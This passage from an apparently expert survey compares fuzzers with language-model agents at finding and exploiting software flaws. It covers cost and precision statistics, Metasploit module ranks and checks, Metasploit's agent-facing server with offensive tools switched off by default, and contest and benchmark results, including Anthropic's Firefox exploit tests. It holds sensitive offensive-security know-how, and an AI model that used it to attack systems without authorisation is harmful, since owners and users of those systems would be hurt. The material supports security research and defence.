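A more serious problem is that p differs from flaw to flaw. Heelan's runs were probably close to independent, since they used the same model and instructions on the same flaw. But suppose someone is looking for unknown flaws with a model that has a 16% chance per run of finding each flaw in one half and no chance of finding any in the other half. The average is still 8%, so the formula still gives a 95% chance of success after 36 runs. By then the model will almost certainly have found any given flaw in the first half and will have found none in the second, so the chance for a flaw picked at random is about 50%. Failures are correlated, meaning that if one run misses a flaw, the next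 is more likely to miss it too. Any such variation in p makes the formula overestimate the chance of success.

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) explains where such blind spots can come from. An agent runs the program to test the flaws it suspects. If it wrongly decides that a function is safe, it doesn't test that decision, and another copy of the model tends to overlook the same unusual case. A hundred runs without a finding are therefore weak evidence of safety, much like a week of fuzzing without a crash. The Chrome team uses several models with different strengths and repeats its scans as models improve, which should help more than rerunning one model.

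Repetition also changes the cost of a discovery. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the full amount overstates the cost of finding that one flaw. The average was a few hundred dollars per finding, though some findings were presumably minor. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. These sums are for running the model and don't appear to include paying the experts who checked its reports.

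### Why precision depends on an oracle

In Heelan's first experiment, 8 of o3's 36 reports (22%) were correct. When he described the discovery of the new flaw, Heelan put the ratio of useful to useless reports at about 1 to 50. Suppose a second model checks the reports, keeping nine in ten of the true ones and rejecting nine in ten of the false ones. That would raise the share of true reports from 22% to 72% in the first experiment, but only to about 15% if the starting ratio were 1 to 50. When true reports are this rare, even a good judge lets through more false reports than true ones, and a judge that misses and misjudges the same things as the searching model will do worse.

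A mechanical oracle is much better at rejecting invented flaws. If the agent has to supply an input that triggers a memory-error sanitizer, it can't get an invented flaw past the check. Anthropic's researchers found no false positives in their FFmpeg search, and Firefox's developers confirmed all 112 bugs that the company sent them from Opus 4.6. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. Precision figures from such searches therefore measure the model and its oracle together, and don't apply to a model that only reads code, as o3 did for Heelan.

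A crash confirms a flaw, but an agent may be right about a flaw and fail to build the input that triggers it, so a rule that accepts only crashes will discard some real flaws. A sanitizer also doesn't measure how serious a flaw is. To check the model's severity ratings, Anthropic compared them with those of human experts it had hired. The ratings matched exactly on 89% of 198 reports and were within one level on 98%.

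Logic flaws have no such oracle until somebody writes down the rule, as with the web shop's orders. Korda and Evron's system can test for some of these flaws, such as a missing permission check, by building a temporary copy of the software and attacking it. But Korda and Evron exclude flaws that can be recognised only by knowing what the program or its protocol is supposed to do.

Carlini and colleagues are more confident. They report that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes intended from actual behaviour, and that it found several complete login bypasses in web applications. They acknowledge that they lack the near-perfect check for such flaws that they have for others. Outsiders couldn't verify the web application findings in April because the software's owners had not yet patched any of them and Anthropic withheld the details.

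Developers can make these judgments easier by writing the rules down. The Chrome team asks them to add files explaining which parts of the browser should trust which others, and a separate "critic" agent uses the files when reviewing reported flaws. Luo and colleagues have the agent write the rules itself. Whenever it decides that a piece of code is safe, it must add the assumption behind that decision to the program as a check. A fuzzer then tries to make the check fail. If the fuzzer succeeds, the agent has either found a flaw or misunderstood the code.

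Luo and colleagues give the example of a contest flaw in Little CMS, a colour-management library. One function seems to guarantee that two counts match, but it skips the comparison for one special format. An agent that reads the function in the usual way judges it safe. A fuzzer alone would have to satisfy several narrow conditions to cause a crash. If the assumption that the counts match is written into the program, the fuzzer only has to make them differ, which happens well before the crash. Luo and colleagues used this method to find 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and developers had fixed or confirmed 16 of them when the paper appeared.

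## Design and records: what makes a Metasploit module reliable

A fuzzer or an agent searches for a flaw, whereas a Metasploit user looks up a finished attack. The user identifies the software and version a target runs, then picks a module that matches. Metasploit Pro, the commercial edition, can also do the matching. According to Rapid7, it builds an attack plan from the data it has on the target's services, operating system and vulnerabilities, and the user sets a minimum reliability for the modules in the plan.

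Retrieving a Metasploit module requires its exact name, and Li and colleagues found that language models often give names for modules that don't exist. One model, asked to list the user names on a login server, produced a plausible name for an exploit module, but the real module was a scanner with a different name. Their agent therefore compares each name with a list of 3,253 real modules and substitutes the one whose name has the most similarly spelled last part. The substitute is a real module, but it may not suit the target.

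### What a module contains and who tests it

A module consists of a description and code. The description gives the flaw's CVE, if it has one, the date the flaw became public, the authors, and the systems the exploit works on, which Metasploit calls targets. Metasploit's *Definition of Module Reliability Side Effects and Stability* also requires new modules to include notes on how reliable they are, whether they might crash the target and what side effects they have. The code triggers the flaw and delivers the payload. Many modules also have a check, which runs before the exploit and estimates whether a machine is vulnerable.

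Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines* discourage habits that make exploits fragile. A module should work with very little configuration, and it shouldn't depend on exact timing or on a memory state the attacker can't control. If it uses fixed memory addresses, the author should document them and link them to particular targets. Authors should list only the targets they have tested the exploit on.

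Contributors have to show that a module works. Metasploit's contribution guide asks for instructions for setting up the vulnerable software, the output of the check, and the output of a successful run against a test machine. Contributors also list verification steps, which they leave unticked because the reviewer repeats each one. The maintainers close submissions that lack test evidence. For specialised hardware or complex licensed software, they ask for a recording of a successful attack. A reviewer without the device presumably has to rely on that recording.

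### What the ranks mean

Each exploit module has one of seven ranks, which Metasploit defines roughly as follows:

| Rank | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Excellent | The exploit never crashes the service |
| Great | It has a default target, and it either detects the right target or checks the version before using an address specific to that application |
| Good | It has a default target, the most common version of the software, but doesn't detect which version is running |
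| Normal | It is otherwise reliable, but needs a less common version that it can't reliably detect |
| Average | It is generally unreliable or difficult to use, but works at least 50% of the time on common platforms |
| Low | It works less than 50% of the time on common platforms |
| Manual | It works 15% of the time or less and mostly just crashes the target, or it does nothing useful until the user configures it |

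The ranks measure different things. Excellent is about crashes, the next three are mainly about matching the exploit to the right version, and only the lowest three come with success rates. An Excellent exploit could in principle fail often, as long as it didn't cause a crash. Rapid7 (2012) defined Excellent more strictly, requiring the exploit to gain access every time as well, "barring environmental factors". It called both Excellent and Great exploits safe for production systems, the machines a business depends on. The current definition of Great doesn't mention crashes, so a cautious tester should also read the module's note on stability.

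The type of flaw largely determines whether a module can be ranked Excellent. An exploit that sends commands the server carries out is unlikely to disrupt the rest of the program. An exploit for a memory error corrupts the program's memory, and a small difference in that memory can make it crash the program instead of giving the attacker access. Metasploit therefore doesn't rank memory-error exploits Excellent except in extraordinary circumstances.

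The definitions set no minimum number of trials, and a success rate estimated from only a few trials is imprecise. An exploit that works in all ten lab runs could still have a true success rate of only 74%, since an exploit with that rate would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that the machines on a real network behave like the one in the lab.

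Contributors can correct a module's rank after seeing how it performs in use. EternalBlue, a leaked exploit for Windows file sharing, became a Metasploit module in 2017. According to Metasploit's change history, a contributor changed the module's description and rank that June because the module had crashed or restarted some systems.

Independent measurements of how often modules work on real networks are hard to find. Metasploit's ranks are the maintainers' judgments, and penetration testers, who could supply the data, normally report their results only to their clients. The ranks are probably a good guide to which of two modules to try first, but I would not read "Excellent" as a measured success rate.

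### Checking before attacking

A check gives one of six answers, and Metasploit can use the answer to decide whether to run the exploit:

| Answer | Meaning | Does the exploit run? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | The check used the flaw and obtained hard evidence, such as the contents of a file | Yes |
| Appears | The version number or another visible sign matches | Yes |
| Detected | The software is there, but the check can't tell whether it is vulnerable | Yes |
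| Safe | The check failed to trigger the flaw, or didn't find the software | No |
| Unknown | The check didn't get enough information, for instance because the connection timed out | No |
| Unsupported | The module has no check | No |

Of the results a module's check can return, only "Vulnerable" is comparable to a sanitizer's report, because it requires the flaw to have had a visible effect. "Appears" usually depends on a version number, which can mislead if a supplier has fixed the flaw without changing the number. "Detected" is weaker evidence still, but the exploit goes ahead anyway, so it may run against a machine that was patched long ago. "Safe" isn't a guarantee, since a check can fail to trigger a flaw that exists, and the user can override that result and attack anyway.

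Checks can also be wrong. Rapid7 (2026) lists a fix to a module for the CouchDB database that had been giving a false positive. Rapid7's *Weekly Metasploit Update* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the maintainers added explanations to the results of many existing checks and made these explanations compulsory for new modules. A user can now see, for example, that a module returned "Safe" because it found a patched version.

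### Few flaws, and often late

Metasploit's index had 6,168 entries in March, more than Rapid7's total of about 4,500 modules, because the index also includes payloads and other components. It listed 1,327 auxiliary modules, which leaves roughly 3,200 of Rapid7's total for exploits and post-exploitation. About half of the auxiliary modules were scanners, and 21 were fuzzers, which help find new flaws, unlike the rest of Metasploit.

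The library is tiny compared with the number of published flaws. Contributors added 139 modules in 2025, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* (2026). The security company Hive Pro counted more than 48,000 new CVEs that year in its *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report 2025*, or about 345 for every new module. This ratio is only a rough guide to coverage, because some modules use several CVEs, others use flaws from earlier years, and some exploit bad configurations that have no CVE.

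The share is low partly because the maintainers ask for attacks on web applications only if the application is popular and widely deployed. A flaw in a program with a few dozen users is of little use to most testers, but it counts as much as a flaw in WordPress in a tally of CVEs.

Contributors may now be adding modules faster. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap Up* (28 August 2026) listed 16 new modules, and the release two weeks earlier had 13. This is about twice the long-run rate of four a week, but both lists include payloads, and a month is too short to establish a trend.

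Rapid7 doesn't seem to publish an average delay between a flaw's disclosure and its module, and individual cases range from days to years:

- Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let an ordinary user take full control of most Linux systems. Rapid7 released a module in the same week that the details became public. A proof of concept had come out with them, which must have helped.
- A WordPress flaw that researchers described on 20 July 2026 had a module by mid-August, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap Up* (2026).
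- Attackers had been using CVE-2026-0768, a flaw in the AI workflow builder Langflow, since September 2026. Its module came out in October, as Ferris (2026), in *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow*, reports.
- The same October release included a module for CVE-2024-9264, a flaw in the dashboard software Grafana with a CVE from two years earlier.

The maintainers can speed up urgent cases, such as flaws attackers are already using, by taking over an unfinished submission. An average based on finished modules would also leave out flaws that never get a module.

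Somebody has to discover a flaw before writing a Metasploit module for it, but Metasploit's guidelines allow modules for flaws that are undisclosed or have no patch. Rapid7 offers to help contributors notify the supplier of such flaws, with 90 days between first contact and the exploit's release.

Attacks that share code are also easier to recognise. Defenders can read Metasploit's source and write signatures, patterns that security software looks for in files, memory or network traffic. Metasploit's developers have been removing some of these patterns. More than five years ago they began shuffling a piece of code that its Windows payloads share, but the numbers this code used to identify Windows functions stayed the same. Rapid7 reports that the developers randomised those numbers too in 2026. These changes disguise the payload, but the exploit still has to send something that triggers the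 flaw, and defenders can look for that too.

### Reliable code and reliable agents

Everyone who uses a module runs the same code, so if a reviewer has seen it work on one version of a program, it will probably work on that version elsewhere. When somebody corrects a mistake, every user gets the correction with the next update. A language model agent may take different steps on each run, even against the same machine. Li and colleagues' agent broke into seven services on a practice machine in 84% of attempts, while two earlier agents managed 49% and 19% on the same targets, so the difference comes from the agents rather than the flaws.

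Once an agent has built a working exploit, someone can save it and reuse it. Suppose an agent succeeds in one run out of five and each run costs $20, so a working exploit costs $100 on average. Starting afresh for each of 1,000 identical servers would cost about $100,000, but reusing the first exploit would cost little more than the original $100. The agent's 20% success rate affects how much the exploit costs to build, but not how well it works afterwards.

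An agent's success rate per run can understate what it adds to an attacker's abilities, because one success may be enough if the exploit can be saved and reused on many machines running the same software. The success rate matters more when each target needs a different exploit, as companies' own web applications often do, because an exploit saved from one target is then useless against the others.

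Kues (2026), in *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, reports finding the WordPress flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for $25. (RCE, or remote code execution, is the ability to run one's own code on somebody else's machine.) The Metasploit module that followed combines two flaws and works on WordPress 6.9.0 to 6.9.4 and 7.0.0 to 7.0.1. It credits Adam Kues and four other people. Its users don't need access to the model or have to pay the $25.

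A saved exploit needs testing before it can be trusted as much as a Metasploit module. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVEs. It attributes much of that year's growth to AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which don't work or are misleading. Metasploit's collection is much smaller, but a reviewer has usually run each exploit or at least seen evidence that it ran.

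A module may fail when the target differs slightly from the ones its author tested, and a user who doesn't understand the flaw can't repair the module. An agent has an advantage here because it can read the error, change the exploit and try again. It makes sense to combine the two by having the agent try the module first and write new code only if the module fails.

### Metasploit's own use of AI

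Metasploit's maintainers accept code written with AI as long as the contributor has tested it. Their contribution guide mentions several AI submissions that "looked really neat, and did nothing" of what they described. Contributors must now declare whether they used AI tools, which ones, and for what. CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, can prompt them for missing information, but human reviewers still carry out the verification steps.

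In March 2026 the project also added a file of instructions for AI coding agents. Metasploit (2026) requires manual verification of all code and forbids binary files without source code. Agents must also make sure that a check doesn't give false positives on unrelated software. The maintainers don't seem to have published a count of modules written with AI, although the new declarations should make one possible.

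The server that connects AI applications to the library uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such connections. The first version, in spring 2026, had eight tools, which could only read information such as the list of modules and the results of scans. The July release had 16, of which 12 only read information. The other four are off by default and can run modules, run checks, end sessions on compromised machines or send commands to them. Rapid7 classifies even checks as dangerous, presumably because they can involve exploiting the flaw they test for.

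The suggested workflow follows the same order as a human tester's: match the target's software to a module, check it, run the exploit, and read the result. Metasploit tried automating this before with db_autopwn and browser_autopwn, but its guidelines say these components "rarely did what users expected" and needed increasingly complicated settings. The maintainers concluded that automation belonged outside the framework, and the new server leaves it there, with the AI application making the decisions.

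Rapid7 says the default settings keep a human in control of every offensive action. That is accurate until the operator switches on the four tools. The switch is a general setting, and Rapid7 doesn't describe a separate approval for each attack. The switch is also a limited barrier to misuse, because agents such as Li and colleagues' can already run Metasploit through its ordinary commands.

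## Controlled tests of finding flaws

The obvious way to compare fuzzers and language models at finding flaws is to give both the same software and count what they find.

### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison gives the fuzzer and the language model agent the same targets and the same amount of help. If a tester tells one tool which test driver leads to the flaw, much of that tool's search is already done. The two also need equal resources, which are hard to match because a fuzzer mostly uses processor time and an agent mostly uses tokens. Money is the best common unit, but few papers report what both tools cost to run.

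Comparing a language model with a fuzzer takes more than one run of each, because both search partly at random. Park and Yun, whose agents look for variants of old flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, took 21 bugs that their agents had found once and ran the search five more times for each bug from the same starting point. The best of nine set-ups rediscovered the bug in only 32 of 105 attempts, so a single comparison between two such systems would depend heavily on luck.

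An agent can also seem to find a flaw that it actually remembers. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of an older set of hacking puzzles that put a leading model's rate of leaked solutions at about 14%. Planting new flaws avoids this problem. It also lets testers calculate what share of the flaws an agent finds, which they can't do with real software because nobody knows the total. But planted flaws may be easier or stranger than real ones.

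None of the tests below meets all of these conditions.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA followed its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and gave teams access to language models. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in the summer of 2025. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source projects written in C and Java. The organisers had made most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones so that no model could have memorised them. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program fail.

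In some tasks, the flaw could be anywhere in the project, and the systems had 12 hours. In others, it was in a recent code change that the systems could see, and they had six hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models. Patches earned up to six points and proofs of concept up to two, so the final ranking does not show which systems were best at finding flaws.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, the report of the winning team, list what each system found and spent:

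| Team | Flaws found | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Theori | 34 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 28 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | $700 | $7,100 |

Together the teams spent about $355,000 on finding flaws and writing patches, including about $79,000 on models. The most surprising result is that 42-b3yond-6ug, in the second row, came within two flaws of the winner even though it built its search around fuzzers and used models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs.

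Sources differ on how many projects and flaws the contest included. Kim and colleagues, writing a month after the results, give 55 projects and 70 flaws. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the organisers' database, give 53 projects. They exclude five that had no test drivers and didn't count towards the score, and find 63 planted flaws in the other 48. Their count is probably better because several of them helped to run the contest, though others belonged to competing teams, including the winner. In their data, Team Atlanta's 43 finds match its 43 accepted proofs of concept, which could include flaws that nobody had planted. Its success rate of 43 in 70, or 61%, is therefore only approximate.

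The systems also found real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about. Zhang and colleagues count 25 of these zero-days in 10 projects, whereas *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives 18. The lower number is probably an early count from around the time of the final.

The results are a poor guide to which techniques work best, because several systems broke down. Trail of Bits did worse after the third of seven phases, and Theori after the fourth. Both may have run out of disk space while testing Wireshark, a network analyser whose compiled test drivers take up about a terabyte. Lacrosse's scheduler ran out of memory, and Team Atlanta's system failed silently on every task involving one Java library. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

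### Credit inside the winning system

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran several components side by side. The most productive, Atlantis-Multilang, combined an ordinary fuzzer with modules that used language models to different degrees. The surviving logs show 118 inputs from the whole system that passed the contest's automatic check. Multilang produced 84 of them:

| Part of Atlantis-Multilang | Use of models | Accepted inputs | Share of all 118 |
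|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fuzzer | None | 58 | 49.2% |
| Starting inputs supplied with the task | None | 9 | 7.6% |
| Fuzzer with symbolic execution | None during the contest | 2 | 1.7% |
| Lists of useful values for each function | Low | 0 | 0.0% |
| Descriptions of the input format | Medium | 8 | 6.8% |
| MLLA, a team of agents | High | 7 | 5.9% |

Nearly all of the other 34 came from separate components for C and Java, which also combined fuzzing with models.

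These shares are based on which module delivered the final input, so they don't measure how many flaws Atlantis would have missed without that module. The modules passed inputs to one another. If an agent got an input past a format check and the fuzzer then changed a few bytes and caused a crash, the fuzzer got the credit. Throughout the trial rounds, Kim and colleagues saw one module's discoveries lead to later finds by others, including the ordinary fuzzer. When a fuzzer and an agent could both find a flaw, the fuzzer is also likely to find it first.

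The shares are also based on inputs, and several inputs can expose the same flaw. There were nearly three accepted inputs for every flaw in Team Atlanta's official total, so shares of distinct flaws could be quite different. Some log entries were lost when servers became unstable.

### The same fuzzer by itself

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues took Multilang's ordinary fuzzer and ran it alone on the planted flaws. Each test driver got 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and they repeated the whole test three times. The table counts a flaw as found by the fuzzer if any of the three runs found it:

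| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the fuzzer alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by the fuzzer, found by at least one team | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The three runs took 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost about $360 at the four cents an hour assumed earlier. That is cheap for 34 flaws, but the test favoured the fuzzer in two ways. It ran only on test drivers that led to planted flaws, while the teams' systems had to cover about 300 drivers and write patches as well. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, so that those tasks would test patching and the sorting of duplicates. But the fuzzer might have found more flaws with a longer run or better starting inputs.

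Java was much harder for the fuzzer. Java programs often require highly structured inputs such as XML, the starting inputs were worse, and many of the flaws made the program hang or run out of memory.

Language models probably account for most of the 22 flaws that only the teams found. Three of the teams had added little but models to ordinary fuzzing, and each found several. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that showed the system a recent code change, so an agent could read the change and work out an input that would trigger the flaw. Others required an input that would survive a transformation such as URL encoding or compression. Randomly altering inputs rarely produces one that does, but a model can write a short program to generate it.

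The teams also missed flaws that the fuzzer found, mostly for mundane reasons. For example, one program crashed only on the second run with the same input, so systems that tested each input once discarded a correct answer.

### FuzzingBrain V2

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, returned to the contest's 40 C flaws with a new version of one finalist's system, this time running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. They compared it with the finalists and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. With the fuzzer's result from Zhang and colleagues added, the scores are:

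| System | Flaws found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 | 36 |
| Ordinary fuzzer, three runs | 30 |
| Team Atlanta's system, in the final | 29 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 |
| First version of FuzzingBrain, in the final | 14 |

The conditions were not equal. Sheng and colleagues gave FuzzingBrain V2 and Claude Code the right test driver and sanitizer for each flaw, which the finalists had to work out during the contest. Claude Code also had up to two hours of human guidance per task. The newer models came out after the final, so they could in principle have been trained on material about it.

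FuzzingBrain V2 divides the work among specialised agents:

1. One agent divides the code into features, such as reading one part of an image file, and ranks them by risk.
2. A second reads the functions one at a time and notes anything suspicious. It describes each place by what the code does there, because models often invent line numbers.
3. A third checks these suspicions and rejects one only if it is certain that the code is safe.
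4. A fourth writes scripts that generate inputs to trigger the suspected flaw. A fuzzer then makes random changes to the inputs that failed while the agent considers its next attempt.

A second fuzzer runs in the background and explores the program more broadly. It starts from inputs that another agent writes, including some based on rejected suspicions. On the contest flaws, the second agent produced about 1,030 distinct suspicions, and the third accepted 96 of them.

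The models cost $1,786 for all 40 tasks. The four failures used more than half of that, because the system kept searching until it ran out of time. Successful searches averaged 12 minutes and $19 when the flaw was in a recent change, and 18 minutes and $35 when it could be anywhere.

Sheng and colleagues also ran ablations, tests in which they removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Flaws found, out of 40 |
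|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 |
| Without the agent that checks suspicions | 30 |
| Without the division into features | 29 |
| Without tools that show what the program did when it ran | 28 |
| Without the fuzzer that works on each suspicion | 19 |

These results show that the number of finds credited to a component can be a misleading measure of how much the system depends on it. In the complete system, the background fuzzer gets credit for 21 of the 36 finds, a larger share than the ordinary fuzzer had in Atlantis. Without it, the system found only one fewer flaw, because the search guided by suspicions could find nearly all the same flaws, though it took about twice as long on average.

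The version that found 35 flaws still used the other fuzzer, so its result doesn't show what models can do without fuzzing. The 19 in the last row understates what fuzzers can do, because Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer found 30 of the same flaws without a model in three runs of up to six hours.

Sheng and colleagues classed 12 of the flaws as hard, and FuzzingBrain V2 found nine of them. Without the tools for observing the running program, it found one. In one hard case, a program reads past the end of a 60-entry table when the seconds in a timestamp are 60. Seconds normally run from 0 to 59 and reach 60 only during a leap second. An earlier check rejects most such timestamps but lets certain historical ones through. The tools showed the agent that its inputs weren't reaching the faulty code, so it tried other past leap seconds until one worked. The search took 127 iterations.

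FuzzingBrain V2 also found the two C flaws that the fuzzer and all seven teams had missed. Both were in versions of curl, a program for transferring data, and one required the agent to encrypt its input with a key from the source code. At least three of the four flaws that FuzzingBrain V2 missed appear to be among the 30 that the ordinary fuzzer found, so the two together would have found at least 39 of the 40.

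### Reaching a branch deep in a program

Shi and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-Test, tests one part of finding flaws, which is writing an input that makes a program take a particular branch. The agent is given the program's source code. The benchmark has 60 tasks across 16 C and C++ programs, and each agent gets one attempt per task, with up to 24 hours and one processor. The researchers ran every task in two ways, one where the agent could check how close an input had come to the branch and one where it had to rely on reading the code.

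The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, succeeded in 55.0% of tasks with feedback and 50.0% without. The averages for seven models were 36.4% and 19.3%. Success takes two steps, reaching the function that contains the branch and then meeting the branch's condition:

| | Reached the function | Took the branch, once there | Succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 75.2% | 48.4% | 36.4% |
| Without feedback | 62.6% | 30.8% | 19.3% |

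The last column is the product of the other two. Feedback helped with both steps, and meeting the condition was the harder one.

Shi and colleagues chose the 60 branches from those AFL++ had already reached, so the fuzzer's score is 100% by construction and includes every branch the agents reached. The test doesn't show whether AFL++ would reach a given branch faster than the agents, because it reached these while exploring freely and nobody measured how long it would take to reach one chosen in advance.

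The scores are also uncertain because, with 60 tasks and one attempt at each, a result of 55% is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 67%. The scaffold made an even larger difference. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in 30.0% of tasks with feedback in Claude Code, 13.3% in its maker's scaffold and 0% in a third. All seven models came from Chinese developers, so the test doesn't cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

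A second part of the benchmark comes closer to real flaw-finding. AFL++ first fuzzed 11 programs for 72 hours each, by which time its discoveries had slowed. Five models then had 12 hours per program to extend the coverage and look for bugs. The best model covered an average of 31% of what AFL++ had left uncovered. Together, the models found 13 distinct bugs in six programs.

This suggests that agents can keep making progress after a fuzzer stalls, but Shi and colleagues don't report what another 12 hours of AFL++ would have found. Some of the remaining code may also have been easy to reach, since all five models gained 26% or 27% on the image library libpng. AFL++ might have missed some of the bugs however long it ran, because the agents were looking for wrong results as well as crashes.

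### Agents on heavily fuzzed software

Park and Yun tested their approach on V8, Google's JavaScript engine, which Google has fuzzed for years. Their system, AFuzz, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for about a month between February and April 2026. It worked through about 750 old bug reports and looked for related mistakes elsewhere in the engine. It found 40 bugs, three of which other people or tools had already reported. Four earned security bounties totaling $35,000. Many of the others violated JavaScript's rules or occurred on less common processors.

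No fuzzer ran under the same conditions, so overlap is hard to judge. V8's own fuzzers had found one of the three duplicates a day before AFuzz reported it. More duplicates would be likely if the fuzzers had been about to find many of the other bugs. V8 also still had bugs left for fuzzers to find, since Fuzzilli kept finding vulnerabilities there in the following months. The two methods therefore seem to find largely different bugs.

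The controlled part of the study compared versions of AFuzz, each with a budget of about $1,000. The version that started from old bugs found three bugs at the highest effort setting, two at the medium and four at the lowest. The version without the old bugs found one, one and none. These numbers are small, but the version that started from old bugs found more at every setting, which supports the earlier case for variant search.

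Dividing the work among agents had a less consistent effect than in FuzzingBrain V2. Given 100 old bug reports, a four-stage team found nine bugs for $2,846 and a single agent found eight for $1,189. For about $1,000, the single agent found eight bugs and the team found three. The single agent often split up the work by itself, which may explain why it did well.

Bajaj and colleagues searched a much wider range of software, including the Linux kernel, Apple's XNU kernel, Windows drivers and web applications. They used general models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They set no fixed budget and ran no baseline, so this was not a controlled test. They report findings including about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, more than 20 of which have received CVEs.

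A fuzzer helped to find those crashes. One of them, CVE-2026-31419, is a patched flaw in the code that combines several network connections into one. It appears only if one thread changes the list of connections within a very short window while another is sending data. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, has tested Linux since 2016, but this flaw lasted more than four years. A fuzzer gets no feedback that it is close until the two threads collide. In Bajaj and colleagues' search, an agent identified the related functions and directed syzkaller at them, which then produced the crash.

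This is good evidence that an agent can direct a fuzzer usefully. But it is unclear how much the agents contributed to the 200 crashes, because there is no count of what syzkaller would have found in the same time without them. Bajaj and colleagues call for research to measure where agents outperform existing tools, where they complement them and where they fail.

Results were less clear without a dependable oracle to confirm the flaws. Agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, having run a proof of concept for each flaw. A second round of agents discarded about half of the reports, and people still found many false positives among the rest. Some attacks worked only in the test environment. In another case, an agent reported as a flaw that one user could see another's data, but the application's rules allowed this.

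### Has the order changed?

Whether language models find more flaws than fuzzers depends on the programming language and on what counts as a language model system. In Java, models were already ahead in 2025. The teams found 14 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, while the fuzzer found only four in all. In C, the fuzzer found 30 flaws and the winning system found 29, although that system included the same fuzzer and cost far more. A combined system with newer models then found 36. Claude Code, a general agent running a late-2025 model, found only 26 even with human guidance, fewer than the fuzzer.

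FuzzingBrain V2 found extra C flaws, but its models cost about five times as much as the fuzzer's three runs, which also covered Java. Spending the difference on more fuzzing would probably have added few flaws because returns diminish quickly. The fuzzer would still have missed the two curl flaws unless it had been able to produce correctly encrypted inputs.

The test results are more consistent on why agents succeed. Feedback from running the program nearly doubled the average score on SWE-Test, and without it FuzzingBrain V2 found only one of the nine hard flaws it had found with feedback. Agents also added most where coverage gives a fuzzer little useful guidance, as with encrypted inputs, logic errors in V8 and the timing flaw in Linux.

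The choice of model also matters a great deal. When Park and Yun replaced Opus 4.6 with Google's Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, AFuzz found nothing in 100 attempts. With GLM-5.1, which is also downloadable, it found one bug in 27 attempts. None of the tests on the contest's flaws used a model newer than the Claude 4.5 family. Claude Mythos Preview and its successors are considerably stronger, so the scores from those tests probably understate what agents can do now. The scores are weaker evidence of whether a current agent would still benefit from a fuzzer, because none of these studies gave the strongest models the same fresh flaws with and without one.

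## Controlled tests of exploiting flaws

Fuzzers find crashes but don't turn them into exploits, so most of the tests below leave them out. Researchers test exploitation in two ways. Some give an agent a known flaw and ask it to write an exploit. Others give it a machine or a network and ask it to break in by any route it can find. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other, because writing a browser exploit, for example, takes deep knowledge of one program, while breaking into a network takes many fairly ordinary steps in a workable order.

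### The Firefox test

After Opus 4.6 found 112 bugs in Firefox, Anthropic tested whether the model could also exploit them. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe giving it the flaws and asking for exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine, which no web page should be able to do. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two working exploits. The researchers concluded that finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting it, which favoured defenders, but they doubted the gap would last very long.

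A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported the same test on Mythos Preview. It produced 181 working exploits, and in 29 more attempts it gained partial control of the processor. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* explains that the test had 50 flaws and five attempts at each, or 250 attempts in all. *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives the scores for three models:

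| Model | Working exploit | Working or partial exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% |

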